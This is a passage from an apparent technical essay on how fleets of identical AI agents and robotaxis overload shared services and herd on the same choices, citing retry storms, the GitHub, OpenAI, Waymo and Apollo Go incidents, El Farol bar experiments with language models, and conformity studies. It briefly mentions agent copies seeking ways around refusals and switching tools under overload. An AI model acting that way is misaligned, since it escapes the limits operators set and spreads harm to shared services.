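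The example is more severe than the real event. If helpers had answered 140 requests a minute from 5 PM to 5:55 PM, cars would have made about 7,700 stops of nearly three minutes each, almost five times the number that Waymo logged in eleven hours. Either fewer cars were in the area at that time, or they requested help less often, or the helpers were overloaded for only part of the hour.

If cars ask for help every 3 minutes, the operator would need at least 119 helpers to remove the queue, and about seven of them would be busy on an ordinary day. Taking 339 cars off the road would also remove it. But if better information let the cars drive 6 minutes between questions, the original 70 helpers would be enough. This is the argument for Waymo's blackout marking, provided that the questions the cars stop asking are unnecessary.

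### When an overload outlasts its cause

In the example, a waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue can never be longer than the fleet. When the lights come back on, the helpers clear the queue in under three minutes. Overload is often worse in software, because a program that gets no reply in time usually sends its request again. When the reply is late because the service is overloaded, these repeats add to the load, which is called a retry storm.

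Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival, and normally receives 700. Each client (a program that uses the service) gives up on a request after a few seconds and retries it up to three times. If traffic briefly surges to 1,400 requests a second, a queue builds until the wait is longer than the clients' time limit. Every request now times out, so the clients send each one four times.

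When the surge ends, demand returns to 700 requests a second, but the service still receives 700 × 4 = 2,800. It works at full speed on requests whose senders have already given up. Unless the clients change, it can recover only if original demand falls below 250 a second, even though it handled 700 comfortably before the surge.

Bronson and colleagues named this pattern metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). It needs a trigger, such as a surge or a loss of capacity, and a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains that the usual framework sorts these failures into four classes, based on whether the trigger and the sustaining effect each add load or reduce capacity. In a retry storm, the sustaining effect adds load.

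In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for metastable failures. According to the summary in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), they studied 22 cases from 11 organisations, and retries kept the failure going in more than half. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Because organisations choose which incidents to publish, these counts can't show how common metastable failures are overall. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls them rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

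Relying on spare capacity alone is expensive. The service in the example is safe from this trap only if it runs below a quarter of its limit. Between 250 and 1,000 requests a second, it works normally until a large enough shock arrives, so a history without failures doesn't prove that it is safe. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and emulated services to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable.

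Agents can multiply retries because several layers of software may each repeat a failed call. If the model tries a tool three times, the harness tries each of those calls up to three times, and the tool's own code does the same, one task can send 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. *Load Shedding Was Built for Humans. Agents Amplify the Storm You're Shedding* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, argues that people who see an error page tend to go away for a while, whereas an agent may retry after 250 milliseconds or look for another tool. When many copies switch tools, they can move the overload to the next service. The post gives no measurements, but its argument follows from how most agents work.

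### Coding agents and a shared limit at GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers store and develop code together, has published the most detailed accounts of a shared service strained by AI agents. In October 2025, it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided to design for thirty times the existing scale, mainly because agents were doing much more of the programming (GitHub, 2026).

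In its April availability report, GitHub (2026) says that on 9 April a bug applied a rate limit (a cap on requests in a given period) to every user of its coding agent, instead of only to the installation that had exceeded it. An update to a client program had also increased traffic to one internal address three- to fourfold, which used up the limit sooner.

About 84% of requests to start a new agent session were delayed, in four waves. The wait peaked at 54 minutes, compared with a normal 15 to 40 seconds. In a second incident that day, an internal service exceeded its limits, and a caching bug kept the block in place after the time window had ended. As in a metastable failure, the block outlasted its trigger, but a stale record, rather than a feedback loop, sustained it. GitHub switched off the faulty cache and gave each installation its own credentials, so that one installation could no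 longer use up the others' allowance.

A retry storm followed on 17 August, according to GitHub's incident report, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026). A new peak in traffic saturated equipment in one data centre, and replies from an internal address slowed down. This triggered a hidden bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor, which made it repeat failed requests for the login tokens needed by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

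Most of GitHub recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the token service did not recover fully until 21:02. Engineers first reduced automatic retries, then refused token requests outright and let the traffic back in one site at a time. People using Copilot through GitHub's command-line program or its app had no trouble in the later hours, because the bug was in a different client. Slow replies triggered the same bug in every copy of the faulty editor.

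Neither account blames a language model's decisions. The repeating in August came from ordinary client code, and people were using many of those editors. The stronger evidence about agents concerns growth. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, chief technology officer Vlad Fedorov reports that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion after April. He attributes the August outages to critical components that did not grow fast enough.

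### What each remedy costs

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. On its own, it leaves identical copies retrying at the same time. If 1,000 copies fail together, they all retry after 1 second, fail again, and retry together 2 seconds later. Jitter, a random change to each wait, spreads them out. If each copy waits a random time between 0 and 8 seconds, about 125 retry per second. As with other random choices, the harness should draw these delays, not the model.

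The drawback is that some copies wait the full 8 seconds after a fault that lasted only one. Backoff also postpones requests without removing them, so it can't fix overload caused by ordinary demand. tianpan.co (2026) reports error rates of 17% for backoff alone, 6% with jitter, and 3% with a cap on retries and a circuit breaker. The post doesn't identify the study behind these figures, so the order of the results is more reliable than the exact numbers.

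Retry budgets limit retries to a share of normal traffic. With a 10% budget, the service in the earlier example would receive at most 770 requests a second after the surge instead of 2,800, leaving capacity for 230 a second to clear the queue. But some requests that would have succeeded on a retry will fail. GitHub is applying retry limits and budgets across its internal services after the August outages. In a fleet, the harness should keep one budget for all the copies, because a thousand separate budgets can still allow enough retries to overload the service.

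A circuit breaker is a rule in the client or harness that stops all calls to a service after repeated failures. After a pause, it lets a trial call through and resumes if that succeeds. A breaker also blocks calls that might have worked, and copies with identical breakers may all test the service at the same moment. GitHub had no automatic breaker for the overload that hit its job system on 26 August. According to its report for that month (GitHub, 2026), engineers had to limit the incoming work by hand, set the limits slightly too high at first, and then had to raise them slowly as the database recovered.

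Admission control limits how many copies may use a service at once and makes the others wait before they send anything. The harness might start 50 copies at a time, or spread a job due at nine o'clock over ten minutes. The drawbacks are that copies sit idle and somebody has to choose the limit and decide whom it covers. GitHub's April bug did its damage through an error in whom the limit covered. Waymo's suspension of rides was also a form of admission control, but it came almost an hour after requests began to surge.

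Load shedding means that an overloaded service quickly refuses less important requests so that it can finish the others, which requires a way to tell them apart. When one of GitHub's main databases became overloaded on 9 February, GitHub lacked switches fine enough to pick out the traffic it needed to block. A popular model release, a Monday peak and a wave of updated client programs had coincided.

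Priorities are harder to set when the copies are identical, because each may describe its own request as urgent. The harness should rank requests by facts it can check, such as whether a car is stopped in a junction or already parked. Refusals should also go to the harness rather than straight to the model, because the copy may start looking for a way around them. Each refusal should include the earliest time the copy may try again.

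OpenAI used several of these measures on 10 February, when demand for GPT-5.2 from paying ChatGPT users exceeded the available machines. OpenAI (2026) reports that staff switched on load shedding, disabled some retries to stop them from multiplying the load, and added capacity. The incident lasted about 105 minutes. That was shorter than GitHub's in August, but the two failures were of different kinds, so the comparison doesn't prove that the early measures were the reason.

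All these measures ration help. A copy can also have a safe default, an action it takes by itself when no answer arrives. A software agent can save its work, release its locks and stop. A car can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out by following the ordinary traffic rules, or it can pull over. Crossing without help is riskier, but pulling over strands the passenger, so someone has to judge in advance which is acceptable. The default may also need a shared resource, since 800 cars that pull over at once need 800 free spaces.

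### Wuhan, where the cause is still unpublished

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number at 100 or more. Passengers could open the doors, but some stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

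In their notice, the police preliminarily attributed the incident to a system failure and reported no injuries. By early September, Baidu had still not published what triggered the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The San Francisco and Wuhan incidents therefore support different conclusions. Waymo's filing on San Francisco documents a shortage of human attention that built up over an afternoon, and most of its cars drove on once they got an answer. In Wuhan, nobody outside Baidu and the investigation can tell whether the cars were competing for a limited resource or had all lost something they needed. In the second case, more helpers would not have kept the cars moving.

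Help for passengers became scarce afterwards. FintecDaily quotes a passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about 5 minutes. Nobody had come after 10 minutes, although the passenger then used the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds. An operator that plans to send a person to each stopped car needs to know how many cars its staff could reach if a hundred stopped on the same night.

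China's government responded by pausing new permits for cars that drive without human intervention, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed sources. Companies could not add robotaxis, begin new test projects or expand to other cities. Baidu's Wuhan service stopped during the investigation, while competitors' existing services continued elsewhere.

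In July, Bloomberg's sources said the pause on permits was gradually ending in some cities, after an industry-wide review that finished in late June (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). By August, people could again book Apollo Go cars in some outer parts of Wuhan.

A draft national standard completed in June goes further than a pause. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), it would require a driving system to handle the situation with its own on-board software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would make a safe default compulsory and address the dependence on remote answers that stopped cars in San Francisco. Whether it would have kept the cars moving in Wuhan depends on the cause, which Baidu has not disclosed.

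## Keeping copies from all making the same choice

A fleet can also overload a resource without a blackout or faulty update to trigger it. Copies that never watch or message one another can still herd, all picking the same server, road, asset or time slot, just as coding agents all start on the most obvious task. The choice may be good for any single copy and bad only because all the others make it too.

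The standard model of the problem comes from economics. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. They can't talk beforehand, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Arthur pointed out that any forecast they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night, and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

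### One hundred copies and sixty places

The bar problem also applies to 100 copies of one agent deciding whether to use a service that overloads when more than 60 arrive. If the copies follow one deterministic rule, either all of them go or none do. For example, if each copy expects the same attendance as last time and goes when that is below 60, an attendance of 35 is followed by 100, 0, 100, 0 and so on.

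A more careful forecast doesn't help. Suppose each copy forecasts arrivals by averaging the last four rounds, which brought 40, 56, 22 and 35. The next five rounds bring 100, 100, 0, 100 and 0 arrivals, and the pattern then repeats. The pattern averages 60, so a monthly report would show average demand equal to capacity, even though every round was either overcrowded or empty.

The copies do much better if each goes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of arrivals then averages 100*p*, with a standard deviation of √(100*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 5 here.

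| Rule | Average arrivals | Rounds with more than 60 | Average unused places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast from the last four rounds | 60 | 60% | 24 |
| Independent choice, *p* = 0.6 | 60 | 46% | 2 |
| Independent choice, *p* = 0.55 | 55 | 13% | 5 |
| Independent choice, *p* = 0.5 | 50 | 2% | 10 |

At *p* = 0.6, overload is frequent but mild, with an average of about four copies too many when it happens. The operator can make overload rare by lowering *p*, but this leaves more places empty. As with the remote helpers, a larger fleet needs a smaller margin relative to its size. With 10,000 copies and 6,000 places, leaving 100 places empty on average keeps the chance of overload at about 2%.

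This safety margin depends heavily on independence. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of arrivals when the decisions of any two of *N* agents have correlation *ρ*:

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With 100 copies, a correlation of only 0.05 makes the variance in the number of arrivals almost six times as large. At *p* = 0.5, this raises the chance of overload from 2% to roughly 20%. To get back to 2%, the fleet would have to aim for about 36 arrivals and leave about 24 places empty.

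Arthur's simulated agents avoided the swings without choosing randomly during the game. Arthur wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the same as five weeks ago", and gave each agent a random few. Each agent followed whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept varying but averaged 60, because whenever too many agents forecast a crowd, few came, which improved the accuracy of the rules that had forecast low attendance.

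That balance required agents with different rules. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents had the same set. The symmetry principle implies that deterministic copies would all rank the same rule highest, so attendance would go back to 0 or 100.

### Old load reports and the better of two servers

In many fleets, each agent has to choose one of many servers. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models jobs that arrive at random and choose a server from a board of reported queue lengths. Joining the shortest queue works very well if the board is always current, but it does worse than picking a server at random if the servers are busy and the board is even slightly out of date.

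Suppose 100 servers each finish about one job a second, 90 jobs arrive per second, and the board showing queue lengths updates once a second. If ten servers show the shortest queue, the dispatchers (the agents that assign jobs to servers) send all 90 jobs to those ten, so each receives nine jobs in the time it takes to finish one. The next update shows those ten as the busiest, and the dispatchers all switch to another small group.

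Mitzenmacher's remedy is to pick two servers at random and send the job to the one with the shorter reported queue. Each server has a 2 in 100 chance of being picked as a candidate, so it receives at most 1.8 of the 90 jobs on average, twice its fair share, however short its reported queue is. Servers with long queues still receive very few jobs. With three candidates the limit rises to three times the fair share, and in his simulations two candidates worked better than three over a wide range of delays. Sending each job to a single server chosen at random worked best only when the reports were very old.

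Varying the age of the reports also helps. All the strategies did much better when each job was assigned using reports of random age than when every job was assigned using reports of the same fixed age, even though the average age was equal. With random ages, some jobs were assigned using nearly fresh information, and jobs that arrived together were assigned using different reports. A harness can get part of this benefit by refreshing its dispatchers' reports at different times.

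A shared board that lists server loads can also count each job as soon as a dispatcher sends it, instead of waiting for the server's next report. Mitzenmacher notes that the designers of TranSend, an earlier system whose queues swung rapidly, used essentially this solution. In simulations with 100 servers, it performed better when reports were old than sending each job to the less loaded of two randomly chosen servers, but it requires every dispatcher to write to the same board.

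These results come from queueing equations and simulations in which the picks were actually random, so here too the harness rather than the model should make the random pick.

### Language models competing for places

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran the El Farol bar game with ten identical copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A copy earned 10 points for going to the bar when it was uncrowded and 1 for staying home, but lost 2 for going when seven or more went. Under the default settings, the copies converged on staying home, so the researchers set the capacity at 70% and described the bar as usually the better choice. Attendance then swung up and down.

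Over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting for less, the ten copies earned 192 points in total. Under the same scoring, they would have earned about 510 by flipping fair coins and about 821 with a perfect split. The copies in this condition saw only the group's attendance and their own history, so they had no individual to imitate. Larger models may do better.

Mori and Johnson tested larger models in smaller groups. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents competed for one or two places. Each agent knew the capacity and the number of players, and saw attendance in the last five to ten rounds. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or for staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

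With four agents and two places, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by a fair coin flip, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents' decisions were correlated because they reasoned similarly.

A simpler explanation, that the agents asked too often, fits these percentages equally well. Four independent agents that each ask 74% of the time would overload two places in about 72.5% of rounds, and at 64% they would come close to the small models' rate. Prompts that changed how eager the agents were to ask also had a very large effect. With three agents and one place, the overload rate was 25% when the prompt told them to be cautious and 89% when it told them to be optimistic, yet the optimistic agents'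 choices were almost uncorrelated.

The comparison of large and small models is weak for other reasons too. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also differed in personality prompts and in how the software added randomness. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Overloading two places takes at least three of the four agents, so if this happened in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent contributed to overload in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper assigns 19 of the 20 large-model agents in its four-player runs to a cluster that averaged 21%.

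An operator who sees similar overload should check whether the agents are sending requests too often, which calls for a lower request rate, or acting in unison, which calls for independent random draws.

### When a mix of models helps

A common suggestion is to mix models so that the agents don't all behave alike. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with seven agents that competed for one to six places. The agents ran on six small language models, with one model used twice. Each condition lasted 500 rounds and had 20 repetitions.

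Each model read the recent demand figures and predicted the next one, but software made the final choice. The software first turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. A number between 0 and 1, called the agent's disposition, set how strongly the agent followed or went against this forecast. The software then chose at random, with odds based on the forecast and the disposition. In some conditions the agents also adjusted their dispositions based on results.

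When there were fewer than about half as many places as agents, mixed models that learned caused much more overload than Johnson's simplest baseline. When places were plentiful, they caused almost none. Johnson attributes this to the groups that formed when agents could also sense and join others with similar dispositions. The seven agents typically split into three followers, three contrarians and one loner, and three agents moving together overload two places but fit into four.

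These groups were still better than one large herd. With two places, the ability to form groups cut overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with mixed agents that learned separately, but it made overload slightly worse when places were plentiful.

The design of the experiment accounts for much of the crossover. The initial dispositions were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so if all the forecasts agreed, the agents' chances of asking would average exactly one half, whatever the capacity. About three or four agents would then ask each round, whether there were two places or five. Johnson's baseline, labelled "identical", consists of independent coin tosses with the probability set to capacity divided by the number of agents. Seven coins are enough to produce a similar pattern without any language model:

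| Places for seven agents | Overload with coins set to capacity | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

Fair coins rarely overload five places because they leave some empty, and so did Johnson's mixed agents. The finding that diversity does harm under scarcity therefore comes from comparing mixed agents with well-calibrated random choice, not with copies that reason alike. Among agents that learned, the identical ones did worst when places were scarce, because all seven could make the same choice. That result supports mixing models, but the calibrated coins beat both kinds of learner under scarcity and cost far less than running several models.

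The study also gives a reason to distrust individual agents' success rates. When the resource had only one place, followers in the version with groups won 84% of rounds even though the resource was overloaded in about 92% of them, because staying away from an overloaded resource counted as a win.

### Copies that can change their minds one step at a time

Attendance is steadier when copies arrive gradually and can leave again. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random on a grid with a bar in the middle. The copies moved up to one cell per step for 1,000 steps and could message others nearby. The bar became uncomfortable once it held 12 copies, and only the copies inside were told this. The prompt gave them no task, but most headed for the bar.

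In ten runs, attendance climbed and then settled slightly above 12, instead of swinging between empty and full. The copies had different positions and memories, so they didn't all make the same choice. However, copies inside the bar still chose "stay" in 42.4% of their moves when it was crowded, down from 76.5% when it was comfortable, and those that had been there longest were less likely to leave. On a server or a power line, the same pattern would mean a small but permanent overload.

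Among copies outside the bar, the share of "stay" choices rose from 39.0% to 81.2% when the bar was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for room, but copies outside got no report on crowding and couldn't exchange messages with those inside. Some may have heard about the crowding from copies that had left. Or the copies still outside late in a run may have been the ones that tended to stay put.

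### Investors that can gain by agreeing

In El Farol, a copy gains by differing from the majority, but investors sometimes gain by doing the same as everyone else. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could either redeem their shares early or stay. Redeeming paid 1. Staying paid more when the economy was strong and less when others redeemed, because the fund had to sell assets at a loss to pay them.

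The strength of the economy is a number *θ* between 0 and 1. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do. So everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both stable, as they are for any *θ* between 0.5 and 0.77. Redeeming is always better below that range, and staying is always better above it.

One kind of investor used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error. These investors all switched from redeeming to staying at about *θ* = 0.56. The other kind were copies of DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasons before it answers. They made the right choice outside the middle range but split within it, even though they had identical prompts and a sampling temperature of zero.

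Their written reasoning showed that the copies chose differently because they made different assumptions about each other. Some expected the others to find the best joint outcome, some expected them to play safe, and some assumed that both choices were equally likely. The researchers think that tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make a copy reason differently. An operator therefore can't assume that copies will agree just because their temperature is zero.

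The researchers then made *θ* the probability that the fund would pay out, which left the average return unchanged. The language-model investors barely reacted. The Q-learners redeemed far more often, even where staying was better whatever the others did. They had similar experiences, and all of them learned to undervalue staying. Each default lowered the value they had learned for staying, and they experimented less as training went on, so they seldom found out that staying paid better on average.

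In another version, each investor received its own private, slightly wrong estimate of *θ*. This led the language models to all reason the same way, redeeming if their estimate fell below a cutoff. At *θ* = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed.

This is a laboratory game with one language model, so it can't show how real markets would behave. The paper cites theoretical work by Danielsson and Uthemann, who argue that AI's speed and reliance on common data could make the move from calm to crisis more abrupt. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators find out which types of AI investors use, and that markets keep safeguards such as trading halts, which work whichever type investors use.

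The game shows fleet operators the risk of randomising every choice. At *θ* = 0.6, if 15 investors redeem, those who stay earn 1.07 instead of 1.20. When copies do better by agreeing, the harness should give them all the same rule.

### Ways to spread the choices

Where differing pays, the operator has several options, shown here for 100 copies and 60 places.

| Remedy | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
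| Random draws by the harness | About 2% overload at *p* = 0.5 | Ten places stay empty on average |
| Assigned slots | Exactly 60 arrivals | Someone must control all the copies |
| Quota at the door | Never more than 60 admitted | Up to 40 wasted attempts per round |
| Price | Places go to the most valuable tasks | Identical tasks give identical bids |
| Fresher information | Smaller swings when choices are spread over time | No help when all choose at once |
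| Different models | Fewer choices made in step, if their habits really differ | Several models to maintain |

Assigned slots are the best choice when one harness runs the whole fleet, and they require no messages. If the copies are numbered from 0 to 99, the harness can add 60 times the round number to each copy's number and let the copy go if the last two digits of the result are below 60. Exactly 60 copies go in every round, and each copy goes in three of every five rounds. Places stay empty if some copies have stopped or have nothing to do.

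When several operators share a resource, nobody has a full list of the copies, so random draws are more practical. Mori and Johnson suggest letting the language model set the probability and ordinary software make the draw. This still uses the model's judgment about how busy the resource is likely to be. But if every copy sets its own probability from the same report, they may all set it too high. One shared estimate, with a limit on how fast it can change, is safer.

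Prices work less well for identical copies than for people. If every copy values a place at 5 credits, all 100 will want one at 4.99 credits and none will at 5.01. A price separates them only if their tasks differ in urgency. If the price is based on the last round's demand, it can also swing like attendance at the bar. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explores bars that set incentives for their visitors. A quota is simpler and protects the resource in any case, but the copies it turns away may all try the same alternative next.

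Fresher reports reduce the swings between servers, but they can't show a copy what the others are choosing at the same moment, and they give copies more chances to react. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that language-model agents often nearly all changed their answers at the start of a group task. They then kept switching far more than people did, even when keeping the same answer could have helped. *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (2026) describes earlier work in which drivers who learned of more routes could end up with higher travel costs, even if they used the information sensibly.

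Using different models is the least predictable remedy, because models from different companies can favour the same answer. In an earlier experiment, all five models answered "7". Using different models is more helpful against shared blind spots than for dividing sixty places.

### Measuring how concentrated the choices are

A simple measure is the chance that two randomly picked choices from the same round are the same. If a share *sₖ* of the copies chooses option *k*, this is

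*H* = Σₖ *sₖ*²

and 1/*H* is the effective number of options in use. If 100 copies spread evenly over ten servers, *H* is 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If 70 copies choose one server and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, *H* is 0.5 and the effective number is only 2. Independent draws are never perfectly even, so a reading of about 9 out of 10 is normal for 100 copies.

A quick test before launch can also provide the measure. In the naming task by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of one model had about 1.7 effective options and people had about 7, based on how often two answers matched.

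The operator should calculate *H* for each round separately, because copies that all choose server A on Monday and server B on Tuesday look evenly spread in the weekly total.

For a choice between going and staying away, the spread of arrivals over many rounds is more informative. The operator divides the observed variance by *Np*(1 − *p*), the value for independent copies, where *N* is the number of copies and *p* is the average share that goes. A ratio near 1 means the copies choose independently. If arrivals from 100 copies alternate between 100 and 0, the variance is 2,500 instead of 25, so the ratio is 100, the maximum for 100 copies. Ordinary busy and quiet hours also raise the ratio, so the operator should compare rounds with similar demand.

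The agents' average choice also needs monitoring, because weakly correlated agents can still nearly all choose the same thing. Mori and Johnson calculated a diversity score from the correlations between agents, and their optimists scored 2.98 out of a possible 3, although nearly all of them chose to go.

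## Limiting what copies pick up from one another

Copies that can see one another's choices have a further reason to agree. A copy may follow the others even when its own evidence supports a different choice, and one early mistake can then spread through the whole fleet.

### How two early answers can decide for everyone

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave economists a standard account of why people copy one another, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. In an informational cascade, someone who has seen what earlier people chose does best to copy them, whatever their own information suggests, so people in the model copy even though none of them is careless or wants to fit in.

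Suppose copies of an agent take turns saying whether a fault lies in the database or the network. Each reads a different log, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier answers but not the logs behind them, and picks at random if the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. Copy 1 gives the answer its log suggests.
2. Copy 2 gives the same answer if its log agrees. If not, the evidence is one against one, and it tosses the coin.
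3. If the two answers differ, they cancel out, and copy 3 is in the same position as copy 1. If they match, copy 3 repeats them, even if its own log disagrees.

Step 3 follows from the odds. If a log is right with probability *p*, the chance that the first two copies are both right is *p* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)/2], which is 0.595 here. The chance that both are wrong is (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/2], or 0.195. Two matching answers are therefore right with odds of about 3.1 to 1, compared with only 2.3 to 1 for copy 3's own log. Copy 4 knows that copy 3 would have given that answer in any case, so it learns nothing from copy 3's answer and makes the same choice, as does every later copy.

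In the remaining 21% of cases the first two answers differ, and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the fleet ends up locked onto the wrong answer is therefore

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 25%

Adding copies doesn't reduce this risk, because a cascade has almost always begun by the tenth copy, and what later copies read has no effect. If 101 copies answered without seeing one another's answers, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

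A unanimous fleet's agreement is also fragile, because it may rest on only two logs. If the harness shows every copy one more log that contradicts the consensus, the odds fall from 3.1:1 to about 1.3:1. The next copy whose own log also disagrees will then reject the consensus.

Copies of one agent do worse than this because their private evidence is often alike too. If every copy reads the same log on half of all questions, the fleet has only one piece of evidence on those questions and gets 30% of them wrong. Its overall error rate then rises to about 27%. The increase is small only because the cascade already left most of the evidence unused. When copies vote separately, the error rate rises far more, from almost zero to 15%. Also, when every copy has the same misleading log, no copy has a contrary log to share.

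### Following a majority when there is nothing to learn

Real language models don't calculate these odds, but many follow a majority even when its choice carries no information. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) describes a study in which groups of up to 1,000 agents converged on a meaningless option. The study had just appeared in *Science Advances*, but its first version and the models it tested are about two years older.

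In that study, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions at random. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. Let *m* be one option's lead, from −1 if nobody holds it to 1 if everybody does. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose that option was close to

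*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If a group is split 60 to 40 (*m* = 0.2), an agent with *β* = 1 joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. At *β* = 3.75, close to GPT-4 Turbo's value, it joins 82% of the time, so the majority quickly grows. When *β* is below 1, majorities shrink back towards an even split.

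Larger groups need a stronger pull to reach complete agreement. For *N* agents, the pull, *β*, must exceed roughly (ln *N*)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models the pull weakens as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, since the timing of agreement among 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. De Marzo told Öz that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

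Agreement on an arbitrary label is harmless, and sometimes useful. The same pull becomes a problem when one option is better. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, and added the model's own preference *h* to the formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

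With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, a copy that sees an even split picks its preferred option 69% of the time. Yet if nearly all of a large group starts on the other option, the formula has a stable point where about 94% stay there, even though each copy would lean the other way if it were not looking at the others.

Experiments confirmed that groups can get stuck in this way. On a question about gender classification, groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B always moved to the same side when they started evenly split. When 90% of the copies started on the other side, virtually every group stayed there. On a question about renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the model's preference was strong enough that every group returned to it. More than 60% of Gemma's opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, as did about 60% of Gemini's and 30% of ChatGPT's.

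A group may keep an opinion even after the agents that caused it are removed. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and the group switched to the option it normally rejected. It kept that choice after the 35 were removed. In a fleet, a batch of copies with outdated instructions could have the same effect, and correcting their instructions would not be enough to change the other copies back.

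### The same model can settle differently at different sizes

In those experiments, each copy saw the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) studied copies that meet only in pairs. In their naming game, two randomly chosen copies each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy remembers its last five meetings and has no instruction to seek agreement across the whole population.

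The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen family, on eleven pairs of words with social meaning. Because running thousands of live copies would have been too expensive, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated populations from those probabilities. Smaller tests with the models themselves closely matched the simulations.

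Some populations strengthened a preference that single copies already had, and some developed a preference when single copies had none. Others settled on the word that single copies disfavoured. A single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more favoured "gay" under the same rules.

Larger populations were also more predictable. Populations of GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 copies, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can fill most memories with either word in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so the result depends on how copies respond to their memories. The size at which the outcome became certain varied from 2 copies, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

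A pilot with ten copies can therefore look balanced even when the full fleet won't be. The game is far simpler than real work, and neither word is a correct answer. But Flint and colleagues found that bias also grew with group size when copies exchanged short reasons along with the words, so the effect doesn't depend on exchanging words alone.

### How a shortcut spreads through shared work

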